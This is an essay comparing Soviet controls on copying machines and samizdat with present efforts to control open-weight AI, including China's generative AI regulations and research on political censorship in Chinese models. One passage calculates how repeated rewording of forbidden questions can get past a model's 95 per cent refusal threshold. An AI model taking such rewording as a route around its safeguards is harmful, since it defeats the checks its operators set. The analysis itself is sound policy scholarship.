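# Soviet controls on copying machines and samizdat as a precedent for controlling open AI

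## How the Soviet Union controlled copying and how samizdat got round it

Samizdat, from the Russian for "self-publishing", means the uncensored texts that Soviet and East European readers copied themselves and passed from hand to hand. The Soviet state restricted photocopiers and tried to make typewriters traceable, but samizdat kept circulating. People who argue about AI now cite this as a precedent because some AI models are just as easy to copy and pass on. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and with suitable software they make up a working AI model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and alter.

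Samizdat circulated in the decades after Stalin's death in 1953. Much of it was poetry, fiction and religious writing that no state publisher would take, such as Boris Pasternak's novel *Doctor Zhivago*. According to papers in the Bukovsky Archive, an online collection of party and KGB documents, the KGB, the Soviet security service, was reporting to the party leadership by December 1970 that samizdat had moved from literature towards politics. The same papers record that in January 1971 the party's Secretariat asked for proposals to deal with it.

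### Controls on texts, machines and people

Censorship before publication was the oldest of the controls, and the evidence for it is the firmest. Glavlit, the agency that the Soviet government founded in 1922 to keep state secrets out of print, enforced prior restraint, a rule that requires permission before publishing. Sergo Mikoyan, a magazine editor and the son of the Soviet statesman Anastas Mikoyan, recalled in *Eroding the Soviet "Culture of Secrecy"* (2001) that Glavlit had staff in every large publishing house and newspaper, that smaller magazines sent their manuscripts to a censor, and that even beer and vodka labels were reviewed. In the late 1970s Mikoyan fought to keep a paragraph by a Belarusian writer, and agreed to lose a phrase from it after Glavlit's deputy chief offered to take the matter to the Central Committee. *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* (Lezina,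 2020) also documents the system, citing Glavlit's founding statute and its 1949 list of information barred from print.

A censor could stop only what passed through a publisher. Someone typing at a kitchen table submitted nothing for review, so the state had to control the machines as well.

The First Department, a security office with close ties to the KGB, did part of that job in the workplace. Working from government and KGB orders, Lezina found such offices (which took this name in 1965) in ministries and research institutes, and also in bakeries, dairies and sewing factories. Formally they reported to the head of the workplace and a deputy for security, but that deputy was usually a KGB officer under cover. First Department staff registered, copied, distributed and stored secret papers, and other employees could get them only through the department. This is strong evidence that the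 state controlled the copying of its secrets. According to popular descriptions, the First Department also kept track of every photocopier and typewriter in the building. That is plausible, but the orders concern secrets and do not establish it.

There is better evidence of control over the machines themselves from Lithuania, where historians can read the republic's KGB files. *KGB operatyvinių-techninių priemonių taikymas prieš antisovietinio pasipriešinimo dalyvius* (Burinskaitė, 2025), a study of the KGB's technical measures against Lithuanian dissent, found that the KGB and the interior ministry controlled the purchase and possession of typewriters and copying machines, including private ones. KGB units had to keep "unreliable" people from working in offices with copiers. In 1971–72 they inspected the republic's presses, type and copying equipment and recorded who worked with it. In January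 1989 they were still checking copiers in Vilnius for unrecorded printing by the new political movements.

An ordinary employee needed a signature to make a copy. Mikoyan needed written permission from the director of the Institute of Latin America, or a deputy, to copy articles for the magazine, though after a while the institute let the editor sign the forms. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits*, a visitor to a Soviet newspaper in 1987 describes six Xerox machines in a back office and a senior official who looked over the material before signing for a copy. These accounts from two different institutions are similar, and they fit the Lithuanian inspections. It is less clear when the rules began and who was behind them. Mikoyan dates them to the early 1960s and credits them partly to the KGB's Fifth Directorate, as the body responsible for ideology. According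 to Lezina, the Fifth Directorate of the 1950s dealt with industry, and the KGB merged it into another directorate in February 1960, so Mikoyan probably has either the date or the office wrong.

The best-known control was the collection of type samples, which were pages typed on a particular machine and kept by the authorities so that they could trace later texts to it. The evidence for the usual account of it is the weakest of any control. According to Mikoyan, offices and shops had to give the local KGB a sample from every typewriter, and this practice began "decades" before the photocopier rules of the early 1960s. But the KGB was only founded in March 1954. An earlier security agency may have collected the samples, but Mikoyan provides no document, and archival support for a Union-wide register that old is lacking.

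What the archives do support is something later and patchier. In January 1983, Burinskaitė found, a KGB chairman's order told units to collect samples from local enterprises, military sites and private typewriters, and to check them against a catalogue that the KGB already held. So a catalogue existed in Lithuania by then, and the KGB was still filling it. (Romania went further the same year and put typewriters under licence by decree.)

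To trace a text, an examiner first studied the shapes of the letters and measured their spacing to narrow down the make of machine or the typeface, then used worn or damaged letters to identify the individual typewriter. In one Lithuanian case, the KGB worked out that issues of two underground journals came from a single typewriter with a fairly new typeface made in Ryazan. One Vilnius shop had received only about 150 sets of that type, so investigators set out to find who had bought them and which repairmen had fitted them.

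An examiner could tell from the leaflets alone that two batches came from the same machine, but needed a sample or a suspect to tell whose machine it was. Vasili Mitrokhin, a former KGB archivist, kept notes on one such case in the Urals. His *Tracking down writers of anonymous letters and leaflets, 1957-74* (Mitrokhin, 2007) describes how the KGB gathered 60 anti-Soviet leaflets in Sverdlovsk in November 1969 and judged that they had been typed on a foreign portable typewriter. Leaflets found the next April came from the same typewriter, but the match did not lead the KGB to its owner. The KGB drew up a list of 176 students, and local people's testimony then led it to the group. The two leaders, born in 1945 and 1946, were older than the investigators' estimate of 17 to 20 for the author's age.

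The method sometimes worked. Mikoyan recalled that the KGB traced a few dozen copies of a social-democratic journal to the typewriter of a Moscow institute director's secretary, who had lent it to a son-in-law. Five or six young people went to jail for a year. The Lithuanian files also record many failures. In 1976 the KGB in Kaunas compared type from a machine with a set of leaflets and found no match, and a 1986 check of the copying equipment in one district also found nothing. Burinskaitė concluded that authors were often not identified.

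Criminal law backed all the controls on machines. In the mid-1960s a court sentenced the writer Andrei Sinyavsky to seven years in a labour camp and the writer Yuli Daniel to five for anti-Soviet propaganda. The University of Toronto Libraries' *About Samizdat* recounts that the authorities convicted Alexander Ginzburg for compiling a samizdat record of the case.

Prison was the exception, however. The KGB's *On the Results of Search for Authors of Anti-Soviet Anonymous Documents* (1976), a top-secret report to the Central Committee, allows a rough count for 1975:

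| Anonymous anti-Soviet documents, 1975 | Number |
|---|---|
| Authors, by the KGB's count | 1,629 |
| Authors the KGB identified | 1,277 |
| Authors it subjected to "prophylactics" | 715 |
| Authors it charged with crimes | 76 |

"Prophylactics" were warnings and preventive talks. From the end of 1972 the KGB could also issue formal cautions. Lezina shows that by 1988 such a warning counted against anyone who needed a security clearance, so the KGB could damage a person's career without a trial.

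These figures cover leaflets, letters and petitions, which overlap with samizdat but are not the same thing, and the number of authors still at large can only have been the KGB's guess. The KGB identified 78 per cent of the authors it counted, but they had produced only 65 per cent of the 10,206 documents, so those it failed to identify had apparently produced about twice as many each. The KGB also told the party that the volume of documents made with presses, photocopiers and stencils was still growing. Twelve years later, the KGB (1988) reported that the distribution of such material fell by 29.5 per cent in 1987, while the number of people involved rose by 9.4 per cent, to 1,663.

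### How readers made copies

People made most samizdat on typewriters, many of them privately owned. Ann Komaromi, a scholar of samizdat at the University of Toronto, told Kristen Alfaro in an interview that typists used whatever paper they could get. They preferred thin onionskin because it was easy to hide and, with carbon paper between the sheets, let them type several copies at once. Some authors and editors asked typists, mostly women, to make exact copies, and sometimes paid them. Some readers also retyped texts for their friends, cutting or changing them as they pleased.

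A typewriter key could mark only a handful of sheets at once, and the bottom copies were often close to illegible (Telfer, 2024, *Collecting Contingency*). The dissident songwriter Alexander Galich sang that the Erika, a popular East German portable, made four copies and that four was enough.

Foreign typewriters also weakened the type-sample system. Mikoyan's father had been given one on a visit to an East German factory, and Mikoyan believed it was the only machine in the family's circle that the KGB could not trace. The Sverdlovsk case suggests he was only partly right. The KGB could recognise a foreign typewriter and tell which leaflets had been typed on it, but it had no sample on file linking the machine to its owner.

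Photocopier rules failed because the people in charge of the machines did not reliably enforce them. At Mikoyan's institute, someone bribed the printing staff to copy works by the religious philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev and poems by the singer Vladimir Vysotsky. When the director found out and banned this, the bribes got larger. Mikoyan describes the general standard as "not allowed but possible", though he knew of no politically dangerous text copied in that section. The KGB tested offices by sending its own people to make copies without a permit, and they often succeeded. At the newspaper in 1987, staff let themselves into the locked copying room after hours. *Samizdat. Between Practices and Representations* (Parisi, 2015) also describes self-publishers using office copiers and even printing presses outside working hours. There are similar stories of programmers printing samizdat at night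 on their institutes' computer printers, but documentary evidence for them is lacking.

Some groups used much more than office machines. The *Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania*, an underground journal, first appeared in 1972. Burinskaitė reports that by the mass searches of 1973 the KGB had found two photocopiers, six home-made presses, an offset duplicator and more than 15 typewriters connected with it. The journal kept publishing anyway, and Burinskaitė concludes that the KGB remained largely an observer in this case, though it did real harm to individuals.

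Still, samizdat never grew into anything like a publishing industry in the Soviet Union. In 1971 the editor Aleksandr Bolonkin proposed replacing scattered typing with a secret network that would print journals and sell them to subscribers. Parisi attributes the failure of this plan to surveillance and repression. In Poland, by contrast, underground print shops multiplied in the 1980s. This difference may be the clearest sign that the Soviet controls had some effect, since they kept samizdat dependent on typewriters.

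How much that mattered shows up in a small calculation, offered purely as an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose each copy reaches one new reader and every reader types five copies. The first round gives 5 copies, the second 25, and the fifth 5^5 = 3,125. Now suppose that only a fraction q of readers retype. Each round then multiplies the number of copies by 5q:

| Share of readers who retype (q) | Multiplier per round (5q) | Expected copies in the fifth round |
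|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3,125 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | about 98 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | about 0.03 |

Circulation shrinks whenever q is below one fifth. At q = 0.1, each starting copy leads to an average of one more copy over all later rounds.

The assumption of one reader per copy is too strict, since people lent samizdat around. If four people read each copy before it fell apart, the multiplier would be 20q and the text would spread so long as one reader in twenty retyped it. Even so, a state could limit samizdat severely without catching every typist if it frightened most readers out of typing, and fear of a type sample could lower q even where no sample existed. Photocopiers would make this harder by increasing the number of copies. If each willing reader made fifty copies instead of five, with one reader per copy again, the threshold would drop from one in five to one in fifty, which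 helps explain why Mikoyan called the machines a nightmare for the KGB.

### *A Chronicle of Current Events*

The most important samizdat periodical was *A Chronicle of Current Events*, a Moscow bulletin that reported arrests, searches, trials and conditions in the camps in a deliberately dry style. The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya launched it in April 1968, and some 65 issues followed before it ended in 1983.

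The editors typed the first copies of each issue of the bulletin, and those who received them retyped it for friends, under instructions to avoid introducing errors. Readers sent news back along the same chain. Each gave information to the person who had supplied their copy, who passed it back in the same way until it reached the editors, whose names and addresses did not appear on the bulletin. Participants needed to know only the people they got copies from and gave copies to, so an arrest in the middle of a chain exposed few people directly.

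This anonymity did not hide the people at the centre for long. In a memorandum of 11 June 1968, about six weeks after the first issue, the KGB named Gorbanevskaya, Pavel Litvinov and Pyotr Yakir as distributors. The memorandum appears alongside the Bukovsky Archive's *Goals of Helsinki Groups*. The KGB knew whom to watch almost from the start and still needed some fifteen years to close the bulletin down, so for this title at least, its difficulty was not in tracing typewriters.

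Meanwhile, the state punished the editors of the *Chronicle*. Gorbanevskaya joined seven others on Red Square in August 1968 to protest against the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and the authorities later held her in a psychiatric hospital for almost two years. In the early 1970s the KGB induced two associates, Yakir and Viktor Krasin, to denounce the *Chronicle* on television, and publication stopped. In 1974 Sergei Kovalev, Tatyana Khodorovich and Tatyana Velikanova announced openly that they would resume it. Arrests followed, and other people took over the work. The bulletin depended on people willing to replace those who were arrested. By 1983 it had ended, because no such people were left or the risk had become too great.

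Komaromi says that the bulletin circulated more widely than any other samizdat publication, yet Parisi cites a calculation by the historian Aleksandr Daniel that no more than a thousand readers followed it. Parisi also cites the sociologists Boris Dubin and Lev Gudkov, who put the share of the Soviet population that dealt with samizdat at 2 to 5 per cent, which would be millions of people. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless most of those millions saw an occasional poem or novel and very few read a political bulletin regularly. Nobody could count readers in any case, and Telfer recounts that even the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn learned only after the fact that people were passing round *The First Circle*.

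The *Chronicle* had a thousand regular readers and would have been marginal if its text had stayed on paper inside the Soviet Union, but copies left the country in diplomatic mail and press pouches. Amnesty International published it in English from February 1971, and Radio Liberty, a station funded by the US Congress, read issues aloud to listeners in the Soviet Union. One legible copy in the West could therefore reach people who had never handled a carbon copy, and no rule on typewriters or photocopiers covered that route.

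The Soviet authorities responded by jamming the broadcasts, transmitting noise on the same frequencies. They jammed Radio Liberty for about 35 years, from its first broadcasts in 1953. When they stopped in November 1988, they shut down between 2,000 and 2,500 jamming devices inside the Soviet Union, according to a US broadcasting engineer's estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stop Jamming Radio Liberty 1st Time in 38 Years*. The scale of the jamming shows how seriously the state took the broadcasts, but not how many people heard them. One modest hint of their reach is that the KGB blamed foreign radio and other "ideological diversion" for influencing 109 of the 1,277 anonymous authors it identified in 1975.

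## Pool's argument about technology and freedom, and the evidence for it

Ithiel de Sola Pool (1917–1984) was an American political scientist who had long studied communication and politics and founded the political science department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His *Technologies of Freedom* (1983) presents a general view of how the means of communication affect political control, and samizdat looks like a good example of it. But Pool's argument is more conditional than the claim that cheap copying defeats censors, and most of it concerns American law.

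### The argument of *Technologies of Freedom*

Pool argued that freedom does better when the means of communication are scattered and easy to obtain, like printing presses or microcomputers. Central control is more likely when they are scarce and a few organisations own them, as with large networks. Jenkins and Thorburn point out in *The Digital Revolution, the Informed Citizen, and the Culture of Democracy* that Pool wrote this when the mainframe computer was still a symbol of bureaucratic control. By his test, a typewriter at home and a photocopier in a locked office are very different technologies, even though both copy text, because only the photocopier requires someone else's permission to use.

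Pool thought that technology influences political freedom but does not alone determine it. Technology "shapes the structure of the battle, but not every outcome", he wrote, and he gave printing as an example. He considered the press the foundation of modern democracy, yet governments had responded to the spread of printing with censorship as often as with press freedom.

Pool warned, in a passage quoted in Hogge's *Revolution at our fingertips*, that repression is most likely after a liberating technology appears, once the beginnings of change challenge those in power. Part of this is true by definition, since no government needs to restrict a machine that nobody has. The rest is a prediction, and the Soviet photocopier rules fit it if Mikoyan was roughly right to date them to the early 1960s, soon after office photocopiers went on sale in the West.

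Most of the book is about law. American law had treated print, broadcasting and common carriers (such as telephone companies, which must serve all customers) differently, and print was the freest. Pool saw computers and cables merging these businesses, and he feared that legislators would extend the rules for electronic media to everything, including text. Brookings' *Technologies of Freedom, Revisited*, a tribute by a former colleague, quotes his complaint that judges and lawmakers had tried to steer technologies they did not understand.

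Pool's remedy was a set of ten guidelines, reprinted in Technology Liberation Front's *Ithiel de Sola Pool's "Technologies of Freedom" Turns 30* (2013). Under them, anyone may publish at will, and the law is enforced after publication rather than through prior restraint. A newspaper can be sued for libel, for example, but needs no permit to print. The same guideline would count against licences for AI models, if releasing a model is a kind of publishing. The guidelines also place the burden of proof on whoever wants to regulate. Pool still left room for some rules, such as requiring carriers to connect with one another or monopolies to disclose information.

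*Technologies of Freedom* focuses on the United States, and three of its nine chapter titles name the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press in the US Constitution. Nadel (1984), in *Electrifying the First Amendment*, described the book as an account of the media and their treatment under that amendment. *Liberating Electronics*, a favourable review in Reason, took it as a case for deregulating broadcasting. Neither that review nor the later essays by Hogge, Brookings and Technology Liberation Front credit Pool with any claim about Soviet copying machines or samizdat, so it is safer to attribute the Soviet application to the later writers who make it. Applying his argument to the Soviet Union is also a bigger step than it looks. Pool based his optimism partly on cheap electronics, but also on the First Amendment, courts that take it seriously and American pluralism, none of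 which had a Soviet counterpart.

Robinson (1984), a law professor at the University of Virginia, disputed Pool's book even as an account of America. In *Book Review*, Robinson agreed that merging technologies confuse regulators, citing a terminal that was part computer and part telephone equipment, but saw no sign of the damage that Pool feared. The Supreme Court had widened its protection of the press since 1964, in the same decades that regulated television matured, which suggests that strict rules for one medium need not spread to another. Noam (1990), in *The Last Bottlenecks in communications*, was more favorable and judged that Pool's ideas had on the whole made headway.

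### The dictator's dilemma and the end of Soviet copier controls

Pool worried that a democracy might regulate too much. Communist governments faced a different problem, known as the dictator's dilemma, in which a regime must choose between the economic gains of an information technology and the control it may lose by allowing it. The machines that were good for their economies could also spread uncensored text.

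Jeri Laber, a founder of the human rights group Helsinki Watch, described the Soviet case in a 1985 review of Donald Shanor's book *Behind the Lines*. Moscow was reportedly negotiating to buy large numbers of Western personal computers while it kept copying machines locked up and spent vast sums on jamming foreign radio. These policies were hard to combine, because a personal computer with a printer is a copying machine, and a text on a disk takes seconds to duplicate.

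Laber thought it unclear how the Soviet authorities would use the computers, and noted that they had no organised programme to teach young people about them. This suggests that a government can put off the dilemma by buying computers for ministries and factories and keeping everyone else away from them. It loses some of the economic gain because few people can operate the machines, but it limits the political risk. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler was later similarly cautious about the internet in *Sentence-sliced Text Chapter 7*, an online edition of part of *The Wealth of Networks*. He wrote that being networked makes it harder and more costly for an authoritarian state to control public debate, though perhaps not impossible.

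The Soviet Interior Ministry gave up its control of copying equipment in 1989, according to the blog of Cobb Technologies, a copier dealer. The blog loosely connects the change with glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of greater openness. It is a weak source, but the date fits better-documented events. The Soviet Union had stopped jamming Radio Liberty in November 1988, and the KGB was still inspecting copiers in Vilnius in January 1989.

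If the date is right, the dilemma probably did not force the Soviet leadership to drop the photocopier rules. They lasted for about four years after Gorbachev came to power and for several months after the jamming ended. Economic need may have contributed, but evidence of that is lacking. The order of events suggests that the leadership first decided to tolerate more open discussion and then stopped guarding the machines.

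### Photocopiers in Hungary, 1985–1989

Hungary's government faced the same choice earlier and let the machines in. In 1984 the Hungarian-born American businessman George Soros set up a foundation there, jointly with the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. The government was short of money and its economics ministry wanted the funds, but the authorities insisted on having their own co-chair, with a veto. From 1985 the foundation imported Xerox photocopiers and supplied them at a discount to libraries, universities, hospitals and other institutions. Until then, Hungary reportedly had no more than a dozen photocopiers, all under strict guard. By 1989 the programme had placed 437. Soros later called it the foundation's most successful programme, though as its donor he was not a neutral judge.

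Muço and Fleck (2024), in *The Xerox Effect*, tested whether these copiers changed how people voted. The fullest version of their work is a chapter of Fleck's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Applied Economics* (2024). They used the foundation's records to find out which municipalities had received a copier, and compared how those places and others voted on three occasions:

- In November 1989 the opposition held a referendum on details of the move to democracy, and the study measures the share of "yes" votes.
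- In the free election of 1990 it measures turnout and the combined vote for the two successors of the communist party.
- In 2016 the government held a referendum against European Union migrant quotas and campaigned against Soros personally. Here the study measures the vote for the government's side.

The main difficulty is that the copiers were not distributed at random. Outside Budapest, the study compares 73 municipalities that had a copier with 2,146 that did not. Those with a copier had about 41,000 inhabitants on average, and the others about 2,300. About 81 per cent of the places with a copier had a hospital, against 4 per cent of the rest. In effect the study compares towns with villages, and towns might well have voted differently in 1989 even without photocopiers.

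Muço and Fleck tried several ways round this. Their plain regression adjusts for measured differences such as population, occupation and education. Their matching method pairs each place that had a copier with the most similar place that had none. They also used an instrumental variable, which here means relying on the copiers delivered in 1985 and 1986. They assumed that politics had not yet influenced who received one, because civil and political organisations became frequent recipients only from 1987. The estimated effects, in percentage points, are as follows:

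| Outcome | Plain regression | Instrumental variable | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" vote, 1989 | +0.1 (not significant) | +4.3 | +2.2 |
| Turnout, 1990 | +0.9 (not significant) | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Vote for communist successor parties, 1990 | +2.5 | +1.5 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Vote for government's side, 2016 | +1.7 | −7.8 | −4.0 |

The estimates differ even in direction depending on the method. Communist successor parties got more votes in places with copiers according to the plain regression, but fewer according to the matching. Concluding that copiers promoted democratic values therefore requires setting the plain regression aside. There is a case for doing so, since it may miss unmeasured differences between places, but the alternatives also have problems.

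The instrumental-variable estimates appear to leave out population and education altogether. Fleck's table of them lists no controls, and the models explain less than 2 per cent of the variation in votes, against 31 to 46 per cent for the plain regression. If there are indeed no controls, the method reduces to simple arithmetic:

effect = (average in places with an early copier − average everywhere else) ÷ (1 − share of the other places that got a copier later)

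In the turnout sample that share was below 4 per cent, so the division changes almost nothing. The 4.3-point gain in turnout is then little more than the raw gap between a few dozen larger towns and many villages. The fact that the early deliveries were unpolitical does not solve this problem, because a hospital library can get a copier for non-political reasons and still be in a town that votes differently from the countryside.

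Some of the checks support the study. Places that received early copiers had not voted unusually in 1945, in 1947 or in the parliamentary election of June 1985, when opposition candidates could stand for the first time under communist rule. These estimates are not very precise, though. The margin of error for 1945 is about 2 points either way for turnout and about 3 for the communist vote, so the check could have missed older differences as large as the 2.2-point effect on the referendum.

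The matching results deserve the most weight because they come from an attempt to compare similar places, and Fleck reports that the matched groups were sufficiently balanced. Still, a town of 41,000 with a hospital has few close counterparts among places that averaged 2,300 people. The 2016 result also changed sign when Fleck widened the pool of comparison places, and Fleck concluded that there was no reliable evidence of a lasting effect. Yet the abstract on Muço's research page, which still lists the study as a working paper, claims both short-run and long-run effects. It also claims a rise in entrepreneurial activity, but the thesis chapter has no table of results for that claim.

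The size of the turnout effect is another reason for caution. The programme placed 196 machines outside Budapest, or roughly three for each town that received any, and 5.4 percentage points is a lot for three photocopiers to add to turnout. Drucker and Gáspár (2025), in *Print It Yourself! The Electoral Impact of Door-to-door Newsletter Circulation in Hungary*, studied a recent campaign in which activists delivered printed newsletters to people's homes. They relied partly on GPS records of the activists' routes to compare areas within the same settlement, which removes most of the difference between town and village. They found small positive effects on turnout and on the opposition vote. A copier in a library reaches voters much less directly than a newsletter delivered to their homes, so differences between the towns probably explain some of the effect that Muço and Fleck found.

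Muço and Fleck also looked for spillovers into places that had no copier. For every 10 kilometres of distance from the nearest copier, the "yes" vote in 1989 was about 0.24 points lower and the vote for the communist successor parties about 0.34 points higher. But turnout rose by about half a point per 10 kilometres, the opposite of what a spillover would produce, and distance made no clear difference in 2016. These figures add little to the case, partly because the copiers were in towns, so a village far from a copier was usually also far from a town's jobs, students and newspapers.

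It is harder to establish what people copied. The political scientist Zsolt Enyedi, a former member of the opposition, recalled that samizdat copied on the Xerox machines soon appeared and made home-made copying pointless. Muço and Fleck's library data are less direct evidence. After a copier arrived, the number of library users fell and each user borrowed more items, while the stock of books did not change. This is consistent with more copying, but people could have been copying textbooks rather than banned journals. The unchanged stock suggests that the foundation's gifts of books did not cause the results, but its scholarships and travel grants could have.

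### Did copying help to end communist rule?

Many writers think samizdat helped to end thought control in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. *Freethinkers Versus the Monsterverse*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that samizdat gets credit for this and adds that its ideas became the backbone of the human rights movement. The claim about the movement is plausible, since a bulletin like the *Chronicle* recorded abuses and connected the people who opposed them. It is much harder to test whether samizdat helped to end thought control.

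Even if its estimates are right, the Hungarian study cannot directly test whether photocopiers helped bring down the regime. Communist rule ended for the whole country at once, so Muço and Fleck had to use local votes as a stand-in. Those votes came late, since Hungary had already declared itself a democratic republic in October 1989, a month before the referendum. Three of the four proposals passed with around 95 per cent support, so a couple of points in a few dozen towns would have made no difference to them. Copiers could conceivably have tipped the fourth, to elect the president only after the free parliamentary elections, which passed with just 50.1 per cent. But it concerned how the transition would proceed, and the transition was already under way. The matching also excludes Budapest, which had 241 of the 437 machines and was the base of the opposition's "flying universities", unofficial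 lectures held in private flats. If photocopiers did help bring down the regime, they probably did so there.

The Hungarian result is even harder to apply to the Soviet Union. Hungary in the 1980s was a relatively soft dictatorship with higher living standards than its neighbours, and Fleck notes that its samizdat already appeared in larger numbers than Soviet samizdat. A foundation with foreign money could place hundreds of copiers in Hungarian public institutions. Soviet photocopiers stayed under official supervision until about 1989, so Soviet readers had no comparable supply of machines for most of the decade.

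The Soviet collapse also has explanations that do not involve photocopiers. The economy was in decline, nationalist movements were pulling the republics away from Moscow, and Gorbachev's reforms weakened the party's control. Copying may still have played a role. The KGB's inspections in Vilnius suggest it thought photocopiers could help the new political movements. But those movements could organise openly largely because of Gorbachev's reforms, and any help from photocopiers came when Moscow was already loosening its control.

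## Whether authoritarian states can control generative AI and open weights

The samizdat precedent enters the debate about AI as an argument that censorship of open models is bound to fail. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. The Soviet state controlled the machines that copied text, and uncensored text still spread.
2. Model weights copy faster than typescripts, and without loss.
3. A state cannot control what people can copy freely.
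4. So authoritarian states cannot control open AI.

Samizdat survived Soviet controls, but its survival is weaker evidence than it seems that authoritarian states can't control open AI. Samizdat reached only a small minority of the population, and political samizdat reached far fewer people still. If open AI repeated that record, an authoritarian government would fail to eliminate it but would still keep it from nearly everyone.

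A file of model weights, unlike a carbon copy, stays identical however often people copy it. One person can also supply the file to thousands, so a model, unlike samizdat, can keep circulating even if hardly anyone else passes it on.

A state may be able to control how people use open weights even if it cannot stop them from copying the files. Anyone who could read could use a samizdat text, but someone with a file of weights needs a computer that can run it and, to have a political effect, a way to reach other people. A state can interfere with both.

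### What it takes to use a copied model

The memory that a model needs follows from its size:

memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which reduces quality somewhat, the weights take up 1,200 gigabytes, dozens of times the memory of an ordinary home computer. Alibaba announced a smaller version with 27 billion parameters at the same time. At 4 bits, its weights take up only 13.5 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can hold.

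The cost of hardware therefore keeps the strongest models out of private hands, but not the weaker ones. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. A dissident may not need one, since a small model can translate a foreign article or draft a leaflet. Hardware will be less of a barrier as small models improve.

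Governments can also restrict downloads, because people mostly get weights from a few large websites, such as Hugging Face in the United States and Alibaba's ModelScope in China. A government can block a foreign site or give orders to a domestic one. That would stop casual users more than determined ones, since a 13.5-gigabyte file of weights fits on a cheap memory stick. Most people in China probably use a licensed app anyway, because it takes no effort to set up, though figures on how many run models locally are lacking.

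Webster doubts that open models threaten the Communist Party, mainly because the state monitors the channels through which people would spread what the models write. Going online in China and posting on platforms with large audiences involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance. In this respect a local model is more like a typewriter than a samizdat text, because it could write a thousand leaflets overnight, but its owner would still have to distribute them through those channels.

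### How China controls generative AI

China's rules apply mainly to services that companies offer to the public. The basic regulation took effect on 15 August 2023. It requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars them from producing content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

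Before launching a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a company in China must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. If the company only builds an app on a model that another company has filed, it registers with the regulator's local office instead. The regulator's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a public notice of completed filings, reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by 31 October 2026. September and October added 133 filed services, compared with 238 in all of 2024. Apps already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing number.

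The Chinese regulator imposes prior restraint, as Glavlit did. But while Glavlit's censors read individual texts, the regulator approves a service and leaves the company to censor millions of answers a day, under threat of fines or closure if it does this badly.

The tests that companies have to pass are in a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation by a research centre at Georgetown University. The main steps are these:

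| Stage | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data sources | Reject any source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content | Sampling before and after collection |
| Filtering training data | Remove such content from all data | At least 4,000 items of each type by hand (96% must pass) and 10% of the data by software (98% must pass) |
| Testing answers | At least 90% of answers free of 31 listed risks | At least 1,000 test questions by hand and 1,000 by software |
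| Testing refusals | Refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and at most 5% of permitted ones | At least 300 questions of each kind |
| Running the service | Screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter banned content | Company staff monitor the service |

The list of 31 risks begins with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. It also includes separatism and harm to the national image, along with pornography, racial discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets. The list combines political censorship with ordinary rules, and much of it would be familiar to a Western company's safety team.

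The standard also limits refusals. Companies must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should answer, covering subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused to talk about China would fail. Soviet censors mostly tried to keep texts from readers, whereas this standard also pushes companies to supply acceptable answers.

The thresholds leave gaps. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of forbidden questions and each rewording has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting an answer. After 14 attempts, the chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51 per cent. Real refusals are not independent, because a model that avoids a topic tends to avoid it however the question is worded. But the calculation shows why the standard also calls for companies to suspend persistent users. CSET also has doubts about enforcement, because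 Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

The rules also cover some models that run on a user's own device. A company that supplies one must have users activate it through official channels, install a keyword filter, keep safety logs and send updates whenever the device connects to the network. Three such services for mobile phones completed their filings in September and October 2026. However, the standard defines a service as content generation offered to the public, so someone who downloads bare weights and uses them alone at home appears to fall outside it. That person has no keyword filter or safety log, and the only restrictions are those the developer trained into the weights.

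### What Chinese models answer

Pan, at Stanford, and Xu, at Princeton, measured how much that training matters in a study published in February 2026. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (three of OpenAI's GPT models and two versions of Meta's Llama 2). The questions came from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. Pan and Xu generally asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations.

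When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some were more often completely wrong. DeepSeek missed the essential facts in about 22 per cent of its answers, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models and about 8 per cent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

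Pan and Xu then looked for explanations other than government rules. If Chinese training data lacked the facts because the state has censored the Chinese internet for decades, models should do much better in English. All the models refused less in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Chinese companies might also have had weaker technology, but the gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 regulation, refused least, although its academic origins could also explain that.

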